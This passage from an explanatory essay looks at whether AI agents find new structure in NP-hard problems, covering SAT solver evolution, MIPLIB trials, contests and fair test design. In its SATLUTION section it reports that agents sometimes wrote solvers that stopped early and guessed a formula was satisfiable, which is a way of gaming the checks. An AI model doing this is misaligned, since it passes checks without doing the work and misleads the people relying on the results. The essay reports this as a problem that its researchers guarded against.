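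Even without the databases, a model may retain some information about evolution. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins better than every open protein language model tested. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that general models rely on memory to predict structures. However, *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) found that three models did well above chance on recently released structures, without related sequences or tools. For one artificial protein, 11 of one model's 20 predicted distant contacts were correct. This is evidence against simple recall of stored structures, but the models may still have recognised a familiar type of protein.

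### What the case shows about hardness

Biologists wanted accurate shapes for natural proteins, and AlphaFold 2 finds them for most single domains even though the general problem is NP-hard. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, because AlphaFold 2 does not solve the general problem. It doesn't guarantee the lowest-energy shape, and there is no reason to expect it to work on sequences built to encode a network puzzle.

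Minimising energy may not be the best way to find those shapes. When Zheng's agents made two attempts at a protein, standard energy calculations identified the better one barely more often than guessing would. Many of the attempts were poor, so the calculations might do better on more accurate ones. But if an energy formula gives a wrong shape the lowest energy, even a perfect minimiser will return that shape.

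The 2020 result also supports the idea that a more capable agent can exploit structure that others have only partly used. Other teams already knew about correlated mutations and templates, and the main databases were public. DeepMind had unusual resources, but its large lead came mostly from a better way of combining information its competitors also had.

That information took decades to collect. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimentally determined structures by then covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Structures from many species were still enough to train AlphaFold. An equally clever program in 1970 would have had very few structures or sequences to learn from, so AlphaFold's success doesn't show that intelligence can replace experiments.

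AlphaFold predicts the folded shape without simulating how the chain reaches it. It therefore doesn't explain how a protein avoids the exhaustive search Levinthal described, how fast it folds or why it sometimes misfolds, as happens in some diseases.

One success also can't show how many other NP-hard problems have natural instances with such useful regularities, and DeepMind didn't pick this problem at random. Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the company had chosen a problem where it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded. Protein prediction had a blind test and a large public archive of solved instances, and many other hard problems have neither.

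## Trials of AI systems on hard optimisation problems

Like protein prediction, SAT and integer programming have large public archives of instances, and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Since 2025, researchers have used these archives to test whether AI systems can beat human-designed solvers.

An AI system can get a better result without finding structure that people had missed. It may have tuned a solver to the kind of instances in the test, retrieved a published technique or answer, or spent more computation on each instance than anyone had before.

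### Agents that rewrite SAT solvers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite the source code of a SAT solver. They started it with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, most of them versions of Kissat. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. One Claude model studies the results so far and plans a change, and another edits the code.
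2. The system compiles the new solver and runs it on 115 trivial formulas to catch crashes.
3. It runs the solver on harder formulas with known answers, and separate programs check every satisfying assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability.
4. If the solver passes, a cluster of 800 machines tests it on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. The results go back to the planning model within about an hour and a half.

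The checks were essential because the agents sometimes wrote solvers that stopped early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable. Yu and colleagues gave the agents written rules against such shortcuts. In a preliminary run without the rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and another 8 produced much worse solvers.

After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition formulas, which the agents had not used. They also ran that year's two best entries on the same machines.

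| Solver | Formulas solved, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Three best SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345 and 344 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 334 |
| Runner-up | 331 |

The best evolved solver left 53 formulas unsolved, a fifth fewer than the winner's 66. The winner had solved 327 formulas in the official competition and the runner-up 321, and running them on different hardware added 7 and 10. The evolved solver's lead of 13 is not much larger than those gains. Part of the lead would also be luck if Yu and colleagues used the 2025 results to pick the three best of their many versions.

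The techniques the agents added mostly adjust methods that people had already invented. One of them, *vivification*, shortens clauses. To test whether the clause "a or b or c" can lose its last entry, the solver sets the clause aside, makes a and b false, and propagates. If this leads to a contradiction, "a or b" must hold and can replace the longer clause. The agents found that frequent vivification sped up proofs of unsatisfiability but slowed the search for solutions. They added a controller that adjusts the effort according to how many entries vivification is removing. They also built in BreakID, a symmetry-breaking program from 2016 that one of the five starting solvers already used.

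This looks more like thorough tuning than new structure. The tuning also helped on the 2025 set, so it was not specific to the 2024 formulas. However, according to SAT Competition, only 184 of the 400 formulas in the 2025 set were new submissions. Another 100 came from the anniversary set, and 116 were older submissions that the organisers had not used before.

The agents also changed focus depending on the feedback they received. They concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas while the main feedback was the number of formulas solved. When Yu and colleagues added the competition's running-time score after cycle 33, the agents turned to satisfiable formulas, which affect that score slightly more. The agents added more than 10,000 lines of interdependent code, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

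People did much of the work. Yu and colleagues wrote the checking and testing programs, and found that the agents often struggled when left alone. The agents were good at planning programming tasks but knew too little about SAT to come up with the right ideas, so in later cycles people chose the general strategy and the agents implemented it. The project cost less than $20,000, including about 90,000 processor-hours of testing and $1,938 for the language models. Those models date from 2025, and current ones might need less help.

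AutoModSAT, which Yiwen Sun, Shaowei Cai and colleagues introduced two months earlier, changes less of the solver. It divides a solver into modules and uses a language model to rewrite the rules inside them, such as when to restart. They reported a 50% improvement over the solver they started from and 30% over the best existing solvers. The advantage fell to 20% when the numerical settings of those existing solvers were tuned automatically, so ordinary tuning can achieve some of the gain that a language model gets by rewriting code.

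### Open instances in MIPLIB

The solvers in these trials have to work on hundreds of different formulas. An agent can instead write a new program for a single instance, so it can make more use of whatever is unusual about that instance.

*GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (Rybin, 2026) reports a trial of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ten MIPLIB instances. Rybin selected instances that were still open nine years after the library's 2017 edition and gave each one to a single agent, with a prompt to find and prove the best possible bounds using algorithms designed for that instance. The average run took 30 minutes. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives the results for the first five instances.

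| Instance | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved a solution optimal | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 (packing) | Proved a solution optimal | 20 minutes |
| bab3 (vehicle routing) | Proved a solution optimal | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | Found a better solution and a tighter bound | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | No improvement | 150 minutes |

These results are impressive, especially for bab3, which has 393,800 variables. But for bppc6-06, the agent only proved that a solution found in December 2019, with value 208, is optimal. A company already using that solution would have learned that it could not be improved, but would not have saved any space.

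Radar Digital contrasts the agent's 20 minutes with the roughly 11 hours that the commercial solver Gurobi 9.0 needed on 48 processing threads. The two times measure different work, because Gurobi had to find the solution, whereas the agent could look it up on MIPLIB's website and only had to prove it optimal. Gurobi has also improved since 2019. If algorithms have kept improving at the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues measured up to 2020, a 2026 solver would be about four times as fast on the same machine.

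Rybin describes the agent's answers as a mixture of custom heuristics, tree searches, specially designed proofs and calls to open-source linear programming solvers. A proof designed for one instance can replace a long search. Suppose 101 parcels weigh 51 kg each and a van can carry 100 kg. The total weight is 5,151 kg, so a relaxation that allows parcels to be split gives a lower bound of 52 vans. But every parcel is heavier than half a load, so no two fit in the same van and the true answer is 101. Without this one-line proof, a solver that relied on the total weight would have to close the gap between 52 and 101 by branching. Commercial solvers already check for this pattern, but an agent that writes its own program can look for patterns too rare to be worth including in a general solver.

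Some of the agent's successes may have other explanations. It had internet access, and the optimal solutions to a small number of the problems were already in the literature, though not on the benchmark websites. Rybin also compared the agent with the public record rather than with a solver and an expert working on the same instances for the same time. That record does not always reflect serious effort, and an instance can stay open partly because few people have worked on it. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten new best solutions for open instances from a conventional local search solver, and in the trial by Gu, Wu and colleagues, agents improved 31 of 60.

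According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier with 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. If both trials used comparable instances, the fact that a single agent succeeded in half an hour suggests that large-scale parallel work was unnecessary.

Rybin repeated the experiment on other kinds of problem. The agent fully solved ten open semidefinite programs, which generalise linear programs. Fast algorithms can usually solve semidefinite programs to any chosen accuracy, so this success has little to do with NP-hardness. The agent also improved many of the bounds on problems with nonlinear objectives and constraints, which can be at least as hard as MILP, and it handled instances with millions of variables.

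In another experiment, Rybin asked the agent to minimise the training objective of a small image-recognition network with 4.6 million parameters. The agent reduced the objective, and the network classified all its training images correctly. However, the network was right on only about 70% of new images, compared with 85% after ordinary training. A better solution to the stated problem led to worse predictions on new images, which are what the network's owner would care about.

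### Better scaling on random instances

A new method for a family of instances is better evidence of new structure than a record on a single instance, because other people can test the method on further instances and perhaps prove why it works. In August 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research, working with GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, proved a result of this kind about radio signals. 量子位's *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the problem and its history.

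A transmitter sends N bits at once. The signals mix on the way and pick up noise, and the receiver has to work out the original bits. The surest method is to try all 2^N combinations and choose the one that best fits the received signals. In 1989 Sergio Verdú proved that finding the best fit is NP-hard in the worst case.

In a two-bit example, each bit is either +1 or −1. One antenna receives three times the first bit plus twice the second, and another receives the first bit plus twice the second. With noise added, they measure 1.2 and −0.7.

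| Bits | Signals without noise | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0.13 |
| −1, +1 | −1, 1 | 7.73 |
| +1, +1 | 5, 3 | 28.13 |
| −1, −1 | −5, −3 | 43.73 |

The first row is the best. But if a search starts from the second row and changes one bit at a time, accepting only changes that reduce the error, it gets stuck at once. Changing either bit leads to one of the last two rows, and neither reduces the error.

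Real radio channels are not designed to be hard to decode, so since around 2000 researchers had asked whether a fast method would work on random channels. They knew that when the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 2 log N, the best-fitting combination is almost certainly the right one, and that below that level even exhaustive search starts to make mistakes. In 2001 Babak Hassibi and Haris Vikalo seemed to have found a fast method, which searched only the combinations close to the received signal. Four years later Joakim Jaldén and Björn Ottersten showed that it was not as fast as hoped. Other methods, including local search and techniques from statistical physics, needed about twice the minimum ratio.

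Papailiopoulos proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can succeed down to the minimum. The algorithm is a greedy search, which repeatedly makes changes that reduce the error. Each step reduces the error by at least a certain amount, which limits the search to about N log N steps. According to the theorem, the gain comes from a property of random channels, not from benchmark tuning or extra computing. The problem is still NP-hard for channels designed to be difficult. Papailiopoulos, a specialist, spent seven days on the work using AI tools, so the result was not produced by an AI working alone.

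A search for better algorithms in June 2026 also improved scaling, though the improvement was measured rather than proved. The test used *planted* 3-SAT formulas, which have a hidden solution. A program makes each formula by choosing an assignment and then drawing random clauses, keeping only those that the assignment satisfies. The measured scaling fell from about N^2.51 to N^1.33, where N is the number of variables. At the new rate, a formula with ten times as many variables takes about 21 times as much work, down from about 324 times.

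An improvement like this grows with the size of the formula. SATLUTION's results show no such pattern, because they count how many formulas of many different kinds the solver finished within a time limit. Increasing the computing for each formula by a fixed factor would not change the exponent, but better tuning can, because a local search with badly chosen settings may slow down much faster as formulas grow. An exponent measured over a limited range of sizes may not hold beyond that range.

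Planted formulas can also have a regularity that most other formulas lack. A clause on three variables can negate them in eight ways, and the hidden solution rules out the one that makes all three entries false. In the simplest version, the other seven are equally likely. Each entry is true in four of the seven, so each variable tends to appear more often in the form that the hidden solution makes true. A solver can get a hint about every variable by counting how often each form appears. A method that relied on such hints would not help on a formula from chip design.

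### Neural networks that lost to simple rules

Some claims that AI beats classical algorithms have failed because the comparison left out a good classical algorithm. The best-known example concerns the independent set problem, which is to choose as many points of a network as possible, no two of which are linked.

In 2022 Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber trained neural networks to find large independent sets, which are sets of points with no links between them. They reported that the neural networks matched or beat existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables. Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi replied by testing a simple method on the same kind of random graphs. It adds a point with the fewest links to the set, deletes that point and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. If a central point is linked to five others that have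 no other links, the method picks one of the five, which removes the central point, and then picks the other four. This method found much larger independent sets than the neural network and, on graphs with a million points, was about 10,000 times as fast.

Newer systems have done better, but in a 2025 comparison by Yikai Wu, Haoyu Zhao and Sanjeev Arora, none of the AI methods tested beat the classical solver KaMIS on the standard families of networks. In many cases they did not match it, even though they ran on graphics processors and KaMIS ran on a single ordinary processor. Some did about as well as the simple rule of taking the point with the fewest links. The order in which one of the trained systems chose points showed that it had more or less learned that rule.

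KaMIS succeeds partly because it uses structure that people had found. Like Weihe's rules for railway stations, its rules shrink the network without losing the best answer. For instance, a point with only one link can always go into the set, because if the best set contained its neighbour instead, swapping the two would leave a set of the same size.

These results are poor evidence about agents such as Rybin's, because the neural networks had to produce the solution themselves, while a coding agent can download KaMIS and run it. The results do show how misleading a weak baseline can be. If Schuetz and colleagues had included the simple rule in their comparison, they could not have claimed to match existing solvers on this problem.

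### Contests against people

Programming contests give people and AI systems the same new problem and the same time limit. The Japanese company AtCoder runs heuristic contests, in which contestants write programs to find good solutions to an optimisation problem that nobody expects to solve exactly. The company Sakana AI built ALE-Bench, a test for AI agents, from past contests and entered its own agent in live ones. In May 2025 the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 contestants.

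In July 2025 an internal OpenAI model competed in the heuristic division of AtCoder's world finals. It led for most of the ten hours, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it and won, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and about 1.65 trillion for the model. The model finished ahead of the ten other finalists.

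Aliyeva (2026) reports in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* that Sakana AI's agent came first in the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 programmers. This is good evidence that an agent can write better heuristics in a few hours than nearly all people can. But each contest uses a new problem, so the winning program only has to beat others written that day, and it may still be worse than what a specialist would write in a month.

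The world finals also have an algorithm division, where contestants must find fast exact methods. In 2025 OpenAI's models were not good enough to take part. The Decoder reports that in 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems and beat every human contestant. Two of the problems were unusually hard even for this contest. After two hours the system had made several failed attempts at both, and no human contestant had solved more than one problem. The system solved the first of the two after about three hours.

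This division tests the ability to find structure more directly than the heuristic division does, because an obvious method is usually far too slow and contestants must notice a property that permits a faster one. The problem setters know that such a property exists. Contestants therefore never have to decide whether a problem is worth attempting, whereas researchers must do so for an open MIPLIB instance, which may have no shortcut. The contest shows that an AI system can find hidden structure faster than some of the world's best programmers, but it does not show how often real problems have such structure.

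### What a clean test would hold fixed

A fair comparison needs instances whose answers nobody has published, or at least the same internet access for both sides. Azam's *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* comes close to meeting this condition. Azam had never published the problem in a journal or benchmark library, but had written about it in an earlier article on testing AI agents. The problem, first set for students at a hackathon, is to connect hubs and terminals in three French cities with as little fibre-optic cable as possible, using loops with short branches. Paris alone has 532 terminals and at least 10^1223 possible networks.

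Azam gave each agent 30 minutes, with and without a "goal" command that keeps it working towards a stated aim. The table shows the final scores, where lower is better.

| Model and mode | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, plain | 32,197 | 32,516 | 32,446 | 32,386 |
| Claude Fable 5, with goal | 31,934 | 32,324 | 35,178 | 33,145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain | 33,581 | 35,539 | 33,663 | 34,261 |
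| GPT-5.6 Sol, with goal | 39,371 | 32,703 | 33,313 | 35,129 |

Fable 5 was better on average in both modes, but comparing single runs could have given the opposite result. With the goal command, Sol's second run beat Fable's third by 7%. Sol's results in that mode differed by as much as 20% on the same problem with the same time limit. Trials that give an agent each instance only once, as Rybin's did, therefore don't show how reliably the agent would succeed again.

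Equal time limits don't make budgets equal. In half an hour, an agent may use a lot of data-centre computing to run its language model, in addition to what its programs use. A fairer limit would be a sum of money that covers the model, the processors and, for people, their wages. SATLUTION's development also needed a cluster that many academic teams could not afford, so a comparison with human designers should give the humans the same cluster.

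The baseline should include several current solvers. ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026) describes preliminary tests of several solvers on 148 small MILP instances, each with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. No solver handled all of them, and each succeeded on some that others failed on. An agent could therefore beat any single solver just by choosing a suitable one for each instance, without devising a new method. It should be compared with a program that runs all the solvers side by side within the same budget, and with an automatic tuner that adjusts their settings.

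The SAT Competition introduced its first AI track in 2026. To win, an entry had to beat the best solver from outside the track. This rule prevents an AI system from winning merely because its AI rivals are weak. Determining whether a winning entry succeeded through new ideas or through tuning would require further experiments.

One such experiment would give the agent instances with shuffled constraints and meaningless variable names. An agent that had only recognised a known instance and looked up its answer would lose its advantage. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret if the original names also showed what the instance described, since using that information is a legitimate way to find structure. The experimenter could instead keep the description and generate new instances from the same source. If the agent's program also works on those, the agent has found something about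 the family and not just one good answer.

Another experiment would give the agent's discovery to the old solver. For example, if the agent noticed that no two parcels fit in one van, the experimenter could add that fact to the original problem as a constraint and rerun the solver. If the solver now finished in seconds, the missing structure would explain the gain. If it still took days, the agent's success probably came from something else, such as a better search program. In the HAWK attack, the gain came from a symmetry that Claude found and anyone can now use. For most of the optimisation trials, nobody has yet isolated such a fact.

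### Whether people with the same tools would close the gap

Comparing an agent with a solver exaggerates the agent's advantage over people. A general solver runs for a few hours on each instance without being tailored to it, while experts can write special programs, as they did for ship scheduling. Azam once spent a week writing a program for the fibre network. An agent that does similar work in half an hour is much faster and cheaper than an expert, so people can afford to use this approach on thousands of instances instead of a few. The larger number of attempts alone could produce many new records, even if the agent never had an idea that an expert would have missed.

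People without specialist knowledge can also use the agents. Rybin's prompt was only a few sentences long, so somebody who knew little about integer programming could have obtained the same proofs. Specialists may get more from the same tools. The SATLUTION agents did better when people guided them, and Papailiopoulos knew which open question about radio signals to work on. But this advantage may shrink as models improve, since Claude already needed little expert guidance in the HAWK attack.

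An experimenter could measure the gap directly by giving the same new instances and the same budget to three groups: experts with ordinary solvers, agents working alone, and experts with agents. If experts with agents did no better than agents alone, people would be adding nothing on that kind of problem. If they did much better, the agents would still depend on human ideas. The first group should include people who are good at writing special-purpose programs, as Dębiak is, because someone who could only run Gurobi would be another weak baseline.
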